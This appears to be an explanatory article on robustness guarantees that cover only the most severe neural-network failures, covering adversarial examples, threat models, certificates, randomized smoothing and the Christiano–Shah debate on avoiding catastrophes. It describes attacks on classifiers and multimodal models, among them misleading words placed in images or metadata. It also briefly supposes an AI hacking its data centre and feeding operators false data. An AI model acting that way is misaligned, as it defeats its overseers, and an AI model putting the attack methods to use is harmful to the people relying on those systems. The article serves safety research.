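# Robustness guarantees limited to the most severe failures of neural networks

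## What does it mean to limit a robustness guarantee to the worst failures?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a medical scan or a message, to one of several classes. It can be accurate on ordinary data and still fail on an input that someone has altered very slightly. Robustness is the ability to withstand such alterations. A robustness guarantee is a supported claim that no alteration within given limits will cause a failure.

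The usual guarantee, *uniform robustness*, requires the network's answer to stay correct under every allowed change to every input, and treats all mistakes as equally bad. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* that most defences penalise all misclassifications equally, although labelling a malignant tumour benign does far more harm than labelling a benign one malignant. A *targeted guarantee* covers only chosen high-stakes inputs, or rules out only chosen harmful outputs, and leaves the remaining mistakes to ordinary accuracy. The most severe mistake is a *catastrophic failure*, an output so harmful that even one occurrence in use is unacceptable. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) aim to avoid such failures in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

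### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make a network fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They added a pattern to a photograph of a panda, no stronger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the label from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

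The attack computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that these small changes add up. If a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, then changing each input by ε can shift the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

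The same method still works on recent medical networks. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell glioma from meningioma, two brain tumours, on MRI scans. It reached 96% accuracy on held-out patients. Crafted noise of size 0.03, on the scale of the normalised scan intensities, changed 56.7% of its answers, while random noise of the same size changed none. The attack changed the answer for 83.4% of the meningiomas and 33.9% of the gliomas. Mistaking a glioma for a meningioma is the graver error, because glioma is the malignant tumour that needs urgent treatment.

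Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so attackers swap whole words instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranked the words of a text by their influence on the network's answer and replaced the most influential with near-synonyms until the answer changed. In one film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" reversed the network's verdict on whether the review was favourable. On a set of long film reviews, the method cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language network, from 90.9% to 13.6% while altering about 6% of the words.

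Researchers disagree about whether such swaps preserve the meaning. The volunteers who judged altered texts for Jin and colleagues mostly thought they did. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT. They had people judge individual substitutions, and calculated from those judgements that 96% to 99% of the attacks analysed did not preserve the meaning. If the meaning has changed, a changed answer may not be a mistake.

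### What the attacker may do

That dispute is about the *threat model*, the set of inputs or changes we assume the attacker can use. Every guarantee holds only relative to a particular threat model.

For images, the usual choice is a norm ball, which contains all images within a fixed distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean distance, so a large change to a few pixels can move the image as far as a small change to many. Both distances are proxies for whether two images look the same to a person, and both are convenient to calculate with.

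Real attackers seldom care whether an altered image looks the same as the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) arranges threat models by how much freedom the attacker has. In the strictest, the attacker receives an input and may make only undetectable changes to it. With more freedom, the attacker may change the input obviously but must preserve its content, as when someone crops a pirated boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. The attacker may also build an input from scratch, provided that it looks innocent or still works as intended, as malware must. In the least strict, the attacker may submit anything. Ziegler and colleagues use a threat model close to this one, in which attackers could write any text they liked.

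A guarantee over a small norm ball can miss very simple attacks. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, gave three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) 52 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They added one misleading word, "benign" for the melanomas and "malign" for the harmless moles, either in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata. Accuracy fell from around 60% to below 2%. The metadata version changed no pixels, so a guarantee about pixel changes of any size would not have covered it.

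### The two guarantees as formulas

Write f(x) for the class that the network outputs on input x, and Δ for the set of changes that the threat model allows. The textbook condition for uniform robustness is:

f(x + d) = f(x), for every input x and every change d in Δ.

This formula requires the network's output to be stable, but not to be correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network which is confidently wrong at x can satisfy the formula by remaining confidently wrong all around x. The full requirement is that f(x) is also correct. A useful classifier cannot satisfy the formula at every conceivable image, because its output must switch somewhere between an image of one class and an image of another, and an image at the switching point has neighbours on both sides. Researchers therefore check the condition at particular inputs and report the share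 of test inputs that the network classifies both correctly and stably.

For the targeted version, let S be the set of high-stakes inputs, and for each x in S let B(x) be the set of outputs that would be harmful there. The condition becomes:

f(x + d) is not in B(x), for every x in S and every change d in Δ.

The harmful set B(x) depends on the input because the same output can be fine for one input and disastrous for another. For example, "benign" is the right label for a benign tumour but a dangerous one for a malignant tumour. The allowed changes include no change at all, so a network that labels an unaltered malignant scan benign violates the condition, even though it may satisfy the stability formula. If the attacker can submit any text, there is no original to alter, so the change d drops out, S becomes the set of everything the attacker could write, and the condition becomes that f(x)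 is not in B(x) for any x in S.

### Three ways to narrow

If S contains all inputs and B(x) contains all wrong answers, the targeted condition is the same as uniform robustness. Shrinking S limits the guarantee to fewer inputs, such as only files that really are malware, and shrinking B(x) means it rules out fewer wrong answers. Xin and colleagues shrink both with a cost matrix, a table of the harm done by mistaking each class for each other class. A zero in the table removes that mistake from the guarantee.

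The same distinction applies to attack results. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a single faint noise pattern that degrades the output of many tissue-analysis networks. It cut the accuracy of one of them, KimiaNet, from 92.75% to 46.89% on one dataset. The danger they cite is a malignant tumour being diagnosed as benign, though their pattern does not push predictions towards any particular wrong class. A drop in accuracy that large rules out any claim of uniform robustness, but it does not show how many malignant samples were classified as benign.

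The third way to narrow a guarantee is to weaken its backing, which the formula does not show. The strongest backing is a proof that no allowed change causes the failure. A weaker one is a bound with stated confidence, where the probability can refer to either an error in the checking procedure or random variation in the input. Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe the first kind in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness. In their account of probabilistic verification, the procedure may wrongly approve a vulnerable input, but with a probability below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority answer, works this way. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) use the second kind in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*. They define a set of safe outputs and certify that, when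 the input varies at random, the output falls inside this set with probability at least 1 − ε (here ε is a small probability, not a distance).

A bound that holds for all but a fraction ε of cases gives reasonable protection against sensor noise. It gives much less protection against an attacker, who will search for the remaining ε. For example, crafted noise changed more than half of the brain-tumour network's answers, even though random noise of the same size changed none.

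The weakest support for such a guarantee is testing in which people or programs tried to make the network fail and either could not, rarely succeeded, or needed a long time. Ziegler and colleagues measure reliability this way, by the failure rate on inputs written to cause failures and by the effort an attacker needs to find a new failure.

### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training produces backing of the tested kind. One searches for inputs on which the network fails, trains it on them, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure as a single objective:

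min over θ of E [ max over d in Δ of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, y for the correct label of x, L for the loss (a number that is large when the output is badly wrong), and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum represents the attack, which picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts θ to make the average of these worst losses small. A targeted variant would average over S alone and use a loss that is large only when the output falls in B(x).

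If we could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small enough loss at an input would guarantee robustness there. In practice, we search for it by taking repeated small steps towards higher loss, and the search may stop below the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of five test images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the search misses little, and they concede that isolated higher maxima could exist.

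A *certificate* closes this gap. It is a proof, or a bound with stated confidence, that no input in a given set causes a given failure. For a norm ball, it is often a certified radius, the size of change below which the failure cannot happen. The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A sound but incomplete verifier never approves a vulnerable network, but it may fail to approve a safe one. A safety claim requires soundness, and many practical verifiers give up completeness to save computing time.

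A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound in practice, because computers round their arithmetic and the rounding depends on the precision and order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the system they run on and use them to mislead the verifier. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

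### A worked example

Take a classifier with three classes, malignant, borderline and benign, where a borderline result sends the patient for further tests. The only forbidden mistake is a malignant tumour read as benign. So S is the set of malignant scans, and B(x) contains the single output "benign". Suppose the network classifies a scan correctly and an attacker then changes the answer:

| True class | Answer after the change | Uniform robustness | Targeted guarantee |
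|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Benign | Broken | Broken |
| Malignant | Borderline | Broken | Intact |
| Borderline | Malignant | Broken | Intact |
| Borderline | Benign | Broken | Intact |
| Benign | Malignant | Broken | Intact |
| Benign | Borderline | Broken | Intact |

Suppose a network gives a malignant scan scores of 3.0 for malignant, 2.5 for borderline and 0.5 for benign, and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose also that its designers have limited its sensitivity, so that a change of size r to the scan moves the three scores, treated as a point in space, by a distance of at most r. For such networks, Brau and colleagues calculate a certified radius by dividing the highest score's lead over the second highest by √2. Malignant leads borderline by 0.5, so the certified radius for uniform robustness at this scan is about 0.35, and no smaller change can alter the output.

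The targeted guarantee depends only on the lead over benign, which is 2.5, and the same division gives a radius of about 1.77. If an attacker makes a change of size 1 that moves the scores to 2.5, 2.9 and 0.9, the answer becomes "borderline" and uniform robustness fails, but the patient still gets the further tests.

Even 1.77 is conservative. A change of that length could bring the benign score level with the malignant score, but the network outputs "benign" only if the benign score also overtakes the borderline score. The shortest change that makes all three scores equal has length √3.5, or about 1.87, so no smaller change can produce the forbidden answer.

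A network can trivially satisfy the targeted guarantee in this example by labeling every scan malignant. It would never make the forbidden mistake, no matter how the scan is changed, but it would be useless. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one with both a catastrophic failure to avoid and a measure of average performance on the intended task that has to stay good.

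## Why might the worst failures be easier to rule out than all failures?

Uniform robustness is demanding, and after more than a decade of research nobody has achieved it even for thumbnail-sized photographs. This makes it attractive to try to rule out only the worst failures, but it doesn't show that doing so is possible. Researchers have offered several reasons to think it is, though some apply only to particular kinds of failure and one doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

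### The price of uniform robustness

The usual measure of robustness is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a fixed set of strong attacks. It is an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack, because a better attack may still succeed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by this measure. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as frog and truck, the attacks may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network on the list classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly and none of the attacked ones. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained reaches 44.04% under attack, and the best one so far reaches 73.71%.

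More classes make the task harder. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024, with ordinary networks:

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Most robust network, unaltered images | Most robust network, under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
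|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet network's score under attack may be too high. The network uses an add-on called MeanSparse, and a more careful attack on a CIFAR-10 network with the same add-on cut its robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

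Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy arises because the best ordinary networks have different designs from the defended ones. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A hospital or spam filter that used a defended model would lose that accuracy across all its inputs, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with.

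More computing power will not close the gap soon. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 list. They also fitted formulas for how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of the data. The formulas predict that robustness will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

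In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, human accuracy on the attacked images was also only about 90%, because the attack had altered some photographs so much that the original label no longer fitted. The uniform demand, as the benchmark states it, therefore requires some labels that no classifier should give.

Many defences have also proved weaker than they seemed when published. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers broke seven of the nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018, and later all thirteen in another sample. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

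### A weaker demand admits more networks

The simplest argument is that, against the same attacker, a network that never gives a wrong answer never gives a forbidden wrong answer, so every network that satisfies uniform robustness also satisfies the targeted guarantee. Narrowing the guarantee therefore means that the set of acceptable networks stays the same or grows, and its most accurate member is at least as accurate as the most accurate uniformly robust network.

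This argument is correct, but the gain could be zero. It also assumes that the attacker's powers stay fixed, and researchers often narrow the set of harms while giving the attacker more power, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A network that resists small changes to existing texts may have no advantage against attackers who can write anything.

Published scores do not show how much there is to gain from ruling out only the worst failures. Known attacks leave the best CIFAR-10 network with a wrong answer on 26.29% of the test photographs, so they can force any particular wrong answer on at most that share. But each class makes up only a tenth of the test set, so the network could have the same average while failing on every photograph of one class, and that class might be the one that matters. The brain-tumour network described earlier failed far more often on one tumour than on the other.

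Geometry is another reason for caution. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these images look like noise to a person. They estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 directions. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. If medical networks are similar, a malignant scan lies close to the "benign" region as well as every other region, so forbidding one wrong answer instead of all of them makes the guarantee little easier to achieve.

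More robust networks had smaller sets. In the most robust of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared, their dimension averaged about 250. It also varied widely between classes, down to 80 for deer in one network. How much a designer gains by narrowing the guarantee may therefore depend on which answer it rules out.

### Falling back on a safe answer

In many dangerous situations, a system can take a cautious action that does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. An assistant can refuse a request, a mail filter can quarantine a file, and a diagnostic program can refer a scan to a radiologist. If a needless referral does harm c and a missed tumour does harm C, referring the scan is worthwhile whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds roughly c/C. If a missed tumour is a thousand times worse, the threshold is about 0.1%.

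This kind of caution does increase robustness. If the designers add one point to the malignant score of every scan, the malignant scan in the worked example has a lead over benign of 3.5 instead of 2.5, and its certified radius against the forbidden answer grows from about 1.77 to about 2.47. However, the network will also call back more healthy patients.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the danger is rarer. If one message in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about a hundred harmless messages for every dangerous message it receives. Some situations also have no safe fallback. For example, a car that brakes whenever its predictions are uncertain is a hazard on a motorway.

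The network itself estimates the probability of danger, and an attacker can manipulate that estimate. Separate detectors for suspicious inputs have the same weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* cites early work in which two researchers evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. With a safe default, less is lost by being cautious, but the network still has to be cautious on the right inputs.

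### Learning with catastrophes

In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler divides the problem of aligning advanced AI into two parts, following alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One part is oversight, which is hard because people struggle to judge a system's outputs well enough to train it. The other is avoiding catastrophes.

Christiano proposed a model of catastrophe avoidance in 2016. His example of a catastrophe was a self-driving car speeding up in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning cannot reliably prevent such events without strong assumptions about how the inputs arise. Christiano wanted a setting where much weaker assumptions would suffice.

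In his model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each yielding a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the designers can show any transcript to an *oracle*, such as a human analyst, who decides whether it is catastrophic. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them. The designers can invent transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is deployed, nobody has time to consult the oracle.

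Christiano measures performance by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He compares that reward with the most that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) could earn without ever making a catastrophic decision. This definition of success reflects the appeal of a safe default, because the agent isn't penalized for passing up gains that only a reckless policy could collect.

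Before each episode, the designers harden the agent with a loop:

1. Search over all possible environments, running the agent in each one to obtain a transcript.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none is, let the agent act.

The loop ends because every visit to step 2 gives the agent a mistake to learn from, and a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds a policy that avoids catastrophe. Christiano bounds the number of visits by the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. When the search finds nothing, it has covered every environment, so none remains that would make the agent fail catastrophically.

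Step 1 is the problem, because the number of environments grows exponentially with the number of observations. Two possible observations at each of 100 time steps give 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. The small changes permitted on CIFAR-10 let each of the 3,072 colour values in a photograph take up to 17 levels, so a single picture can have up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions, far too many to list. Looking only for catastrophes does not shorten this search, because any of those versions might cause one.

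Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a second AI, the adversary, plays the role of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Each time it succeeds, the adversary is rewarded and the agent trains on the example. Once the adversary has failed N times in a row, the agent proceeds to a real episode. The designers then have to hope that the adversary could have provoked any catastrophe that the real world can.

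Christiano did not expect this to work on its own. In 2018 he gave a hypothetical example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Finding the 25th failure would then take more than a year, and finding the 40th about 35,000 years, but either could occur in the world at any time.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a stronger version of the same point. An adversary has to find every way in which the agent could fail, because a single missed failure is enough for a catastrophe. Shah thought a sufficiently well-informed adversary might manage this, but saw no strong argument by which anyone could know that it had. Christiano's suggestions all make the adversary's job easier, for example by giving it tools to inspect the agent's internal workings or letting it alter some of the agent's internal computation directly. These would help to find more failures,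 but they do not provide an argument that none remain.

Shah also questioned the assumption that a catastrophe-free policy exists. Suppose the environment can do anything that a computer could simulate, and the oracle judges only what the agent observes. Then for any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does, so every policy fails. Avoiding this requires either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. Christiano's requirement of a catastrophically bad decision already partly does the latter. But the oracle must then determine whether the agent could have known that its actions would cause harm, which is much harder than recognising a disaster.

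This objection has little force for a classifier, because its only decision is which label to assign. A network that labels every scan malignant never makes the forbidden mistake of labeling a malignant scan benign. The objection matters for agents that act over many steps in an environment that also acts.

His third objection concerns the specification, the exact statement of which behaviour counts as a failure. A proof needs one, and Shah regarded our inability to write down what we want from an advanced AI as a central difficulty of AI safety. Christiano agreed that this looked at first like a fatal flaw. He proposed three ways around it and thought none of them sufficient alone:

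- Train a slow but reliable model of the human overseer and use it as the specification. Nobody needs to run it once the system is in use, so it can be much slower than the system it checks.
- Build the overseer in stages from a simple process that people already trust, and use verification to carry that trust from each stage to the next.
- Do without a written specification. Take an external checker that recognises catastrophes, extend it to a broader and more abstract set of attacks that is easier to search, and look for any attack in that set that succeeds.

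Shah replied that consulting a learned overseer takes a lot of compute, whereas most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification. Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the system should only somewhat increase the compute needed for verification. Shah's concern was the number of consultations, which he expected to be orders of magnitude higher for a worst-case guarantee than for training. He expected this ratio to grow as the environment becomes more complex.

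Narrowing the guarantee to the worst failures helps more with the objection that correct behaviour is hard to specify than with the other objections. Nobody can write down everything that a good diagnosis requires, but "never label a malignant tumour benign" is exact, provided that biopsies have settled which tumours are malignant. "Never help anyone cause mass harm" is just as narrow in intent, but almost everything in it still has to be defined.

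### Easy properties and slack

Christiano responded to the worry about overhead by suggesting that verification might add little if the safety property is easy to satisfy while the behaviour being trained is hard and uses almost all of the model's capacity. His examples of easy properties were those that a randomly initialised model satisfies and those that, for any given model, some nearby model satisfies. Shah accepted that high overhead was therefore not a clear obstacle in every case.

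In his 2018 discussion, Christiano added that the model should satisfy the property "with slack", meaning by a comfortable margin. Slack matters because practical verifiers are imprecise. Suppose that under the worst allowed change, the malignant score still leads the benign score by 2.0 points, and that a fast verifier overestimates the attacker's effect by 1.5. The verifier can still prove a lead of 0.5. If the true lead were 1.0, the network would still avoid the forbidden mistake, but the same verifier could not prove it, and the designers would need a slower, more exact one.

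Whether a property is easy in this sense depends heavily on the task. A random language model produces gibberish, so it will practically never write working instructions for a weapon, whereas a random classifier with three labels may well call a malignant scan benign. Designers can make the classifier safer with a small change, such as raising its malignant score, but this causes more false alarms. The argument is therefore stronger for systems that generate complicated outputs than for systems that sort inputs into a few classes.

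### Malign and benign failures

Christiano's optimism also rested on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. In a *malign* failure, it continues to behave competently but applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable in the worst case, while eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible.

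The word "benign" is misleading, because Christiano explicitly included failures that serve an outside attacker. He compared them to security vulnerabilities and accepted that they could contribute to an existential catastrophe when the stakes are high. By his definition, a malware classifier that lets a disguised virus through fails benignly, and so does a language model that a user tricks into explaining how to make a poison. His case for optimism did not claim that these failures could be ruled out. Much of the work on targeted guarantees concerns such attacks, so that work needs a different argument.

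Christiano thought malign failures would be easier to catch because training makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data. Any part of the model that is clever enough to pursue an unintended goal must therefore have been doing something on that data, and inspectors could look for it there instead of imagining every possible input. This doesn't work for benign failures, because a model can perform badly in a situation that no part of it has dealt with before.

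He also admitted that the boundary between ordinary incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal can blur. For example, a system might predict what people want and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction starts out as the first kind of failure, but the search can turn it into the second.

### Catastrophes that take skill

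Redwood Research, which ran the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, made a related argument after the experiment fell well short of its goal. The aim was to use a classifier to stop a language model from continuing stories in ways that injured someone. The classifier could let a passage through by accident if it failed to understand that the passage described an injury. One commenter's example was the phrase "his mitochondria were liberated", which only a reader who knows some biology would recognise as harm. Even a model using its full ability to detect injuries would miss such cases.

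The Redwood researchers were most worried about a different kind of catastrophe, such as an AI hacking into the data centre where it is running and feeding its operators false data so that everything looks fine. No system does that by accident, and a model capable of it should be able to avoid it easily by not attempting it.

To test the idea, the researchers suggested changing their task to count only vividly described injuries and to train the model that writes the story instead of a classifier that checks it. A very weak model would then almost never fail, and a strong one would fail only because it understood how to describe an injury, so it should also be able to learn to avoid describing one. The researchers left open whether this would work.

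This makes the slack argument more concrete, since even random models do not hack data centres. But it shows only that the model is capable of following a safe policy. Training still has to instil that policy for every input, including inputs an attacker writes to elicit the hacking skill. The argument also does not extend to filters, because a classifier that guards a capable model must recognise harm to block it, and can still fail because it lacks the knowledge to do so.

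### The pessimistic case

Even if all these arguments hold, systems could grow more capable while their worst-case behaviour stays poor. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues for this forecast. Its main example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Letting KataGo search further ahead did not fix the weakness. A later version of the attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

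Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, since Go programs are built to resist an opponent. But Go is weaker evidence against Redwood's argument, because losing a game takes no skill.

The essay also estimates the odds of solving robustness, which it counts as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. The estimates are directly relevant to targeted guarantees because this definition allows lesser failures, such as an attacker tricking a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. Even by this low bar, the essay gives a 20% chance of a solution before the arrival of transformative AI (AI that reshapes the world economy), a 45% chance of one afterwards, and a 35% chance that there is never one. These are subjective estimates from 2023. The essay also cites cryptography as a hopeful precedent. Attackers broke ciphers for decades, but the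 standard that cryptographers adopted in 2001 has held up ever since.

FAR.AI called for measurements of whether robustness improves more slowly than capability as systems grow. A year later, Bartoldson and colleagues published formulas that provide one such measurement for CIFAR-10, where ordinary accuracy is close to 100% and robust accuracy rises slowly towards its plateau. This supports pessimism about uniform robustness, but it doesn't show how the most severe errors alone would scale, because the formulas weight every error equally.

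### Why a weaker property can be just as hard to prove

Even if a network never makes the forbidden mistake, proving it may take as much work as proving uniform robustness. A verifier can prove that a ten-class network classifies one photograph robustly by showing that the correct class outscores each of the nine others under every allowed change. To rule out one wrong answer, it needs only one of those comparisons. That divides the work by nine at most, and the verifier must still analyze the same network over the same 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the photograph.

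With two classes, the worst failures are no easier to rule out than all failures. For the network that separates glioma from meningioma, the only possible mistake on a glioma scan is to call it meningioma, so forbidding that mistake is the same as requiring uniform robustness at that scan. A method that could always prove targeted guarantees quickly would therefore also prove uniform robustness quickly for every two-class network. For common kinds of network, the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

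Restricting the guarantee to fewer inputs saves work when those inputs are a fixed list, such as a thousand malignant scans, because the verifier can skip all other scans. It saves much less when the guarantee has to cover every piece of malware that anyone could write. No list of all such malware exists, and the verifier can't start without an exact description of the whole set.

Ruling out only the worst failures takes much less computation only if the network scores the forbidden answer far below the correct one, because a fast, imprecise verifier is then good enough. The geometry that Salvatore and colleagues found suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce this gap, so designers have to create it. A targeted guarantee lets them widen that one gap without changing the gaps for the other eight wrong answers.

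## How can a certificate cover only the costly mistakes?

Designers have to specify which gap matters before they can widen it. They can do this with a cost matrix, which lists the harm of each possible mistake. In the example with malignant, borderline and benign tumours, the only entry above zero is for a malignant tumour classified as benign.

The entries can also express degrees of harm. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) considered a cheque forger, who profits when a network reads a digit as a larger one. They set the cost of reading i as j to (j − i)² if j is larger than i and to zero otherwise, so reading a 1 as a 9 has a cost of 64 and reading it as a 2 has a cost of 1.

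### The first certificates to use a cost matrix

Zhang and Evans adapted an existing proof method for networks built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The attacker's change lets each unit's input vary over an interval. If the interval includes zero, the graph of the unit's output against its input bends at zero, and a network has so many of these bends that computing the exact set of possible scores is intractable. The method replaces each bent line with the triangle that encloses it.

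This step, a *convex relaxation*, enlarges the set of possible scores but gives it a simple shape. That makes it quick to compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead over any chosen wrong class. If the bound is positive, no allowed change can put the wrong class ahead. The method is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe input but can fail to certify a safe one, because the enlarged set also contains scores that no allowed change produces.

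Zhang and Evans required the correct class to have a positive lead only over classes with a cost above zero. They also trained the network to meet this requirement by adding a penalty that grows as any of those leads shrinks, weighted by that class's cost.

They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to a fifth of its range. After training for uniform robustness, 10.08% of the 4s had no certificate against being read as a 9. Training against that one mistake cut the figure to 1.02%. When half of the 90 possible mistakes counted as costly, the improvement was much smaller, from 14.45% to 9.97% for mistakes on odd digits.

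On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, the share of frog images not certified against being misclassified as birds fell from 19.90% to 1.20%, and ordinary error fell from 31.80% to 27.88%. Narrowing the certificate to costly mistakes may not explain all of the improvement, because the new training objective also had an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, which the baseline lacked.

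Zhang and Evans acknowledged that their technique was limited to toy models and simple kinds of attack. In the worst case, the computation required by the underlying method grows with the square of the network's size. Even with a faster approximation, their CIFAR-10 networks misclassified at least 24% of the unaltered photographs.

### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced a version that makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The most common answer is the output. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the *smoothed classifier*, and not to the network on its own.

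The vote is stable because the noise blurs the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a small distance, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, so the vote shares cannot differ by much. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a class has vote share p at the original image. After a change of ℓ2 size r, its share must lie between

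Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. These limits hold for any network.

In the worst case, the attacker pushes the correct class down to its lower limit and the runner-up to its upper limit. If p_A and p_B are their original shares, the two limits meet at the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

### Replacing the runner-up with the costly answer

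The runner-up is often a harmless mistake, so Xin and colleagues keep the formula but change what p_B stands for. In their *groupwise* radius, p_B is the largest vote share among the costly answers for that image. In their *pairwise* radius, it is the vote share of one particular costly answer.

For example, with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier might assign 0.60 of an image's noisy copies to the correct class, 0.30 to one harmless error, 0.02 to the only costly error and 0.08 to other harmless errors. The values of Φ⁻¹ for the first three shares are 0.253, −0.524 and −2.054.

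- The standard radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524), or about 0.19.
- The targeted radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 2.054), or about 0.58.

A change of size 0.58 could raise the harmless error's share to as much as 74%, so the output may well be wrong. But no smaller change can put the costly error ahead of the correct class, because the costly error's highest possible share doesn't reach the correct class's lowest possible share until 0.58, where both are about 18%.

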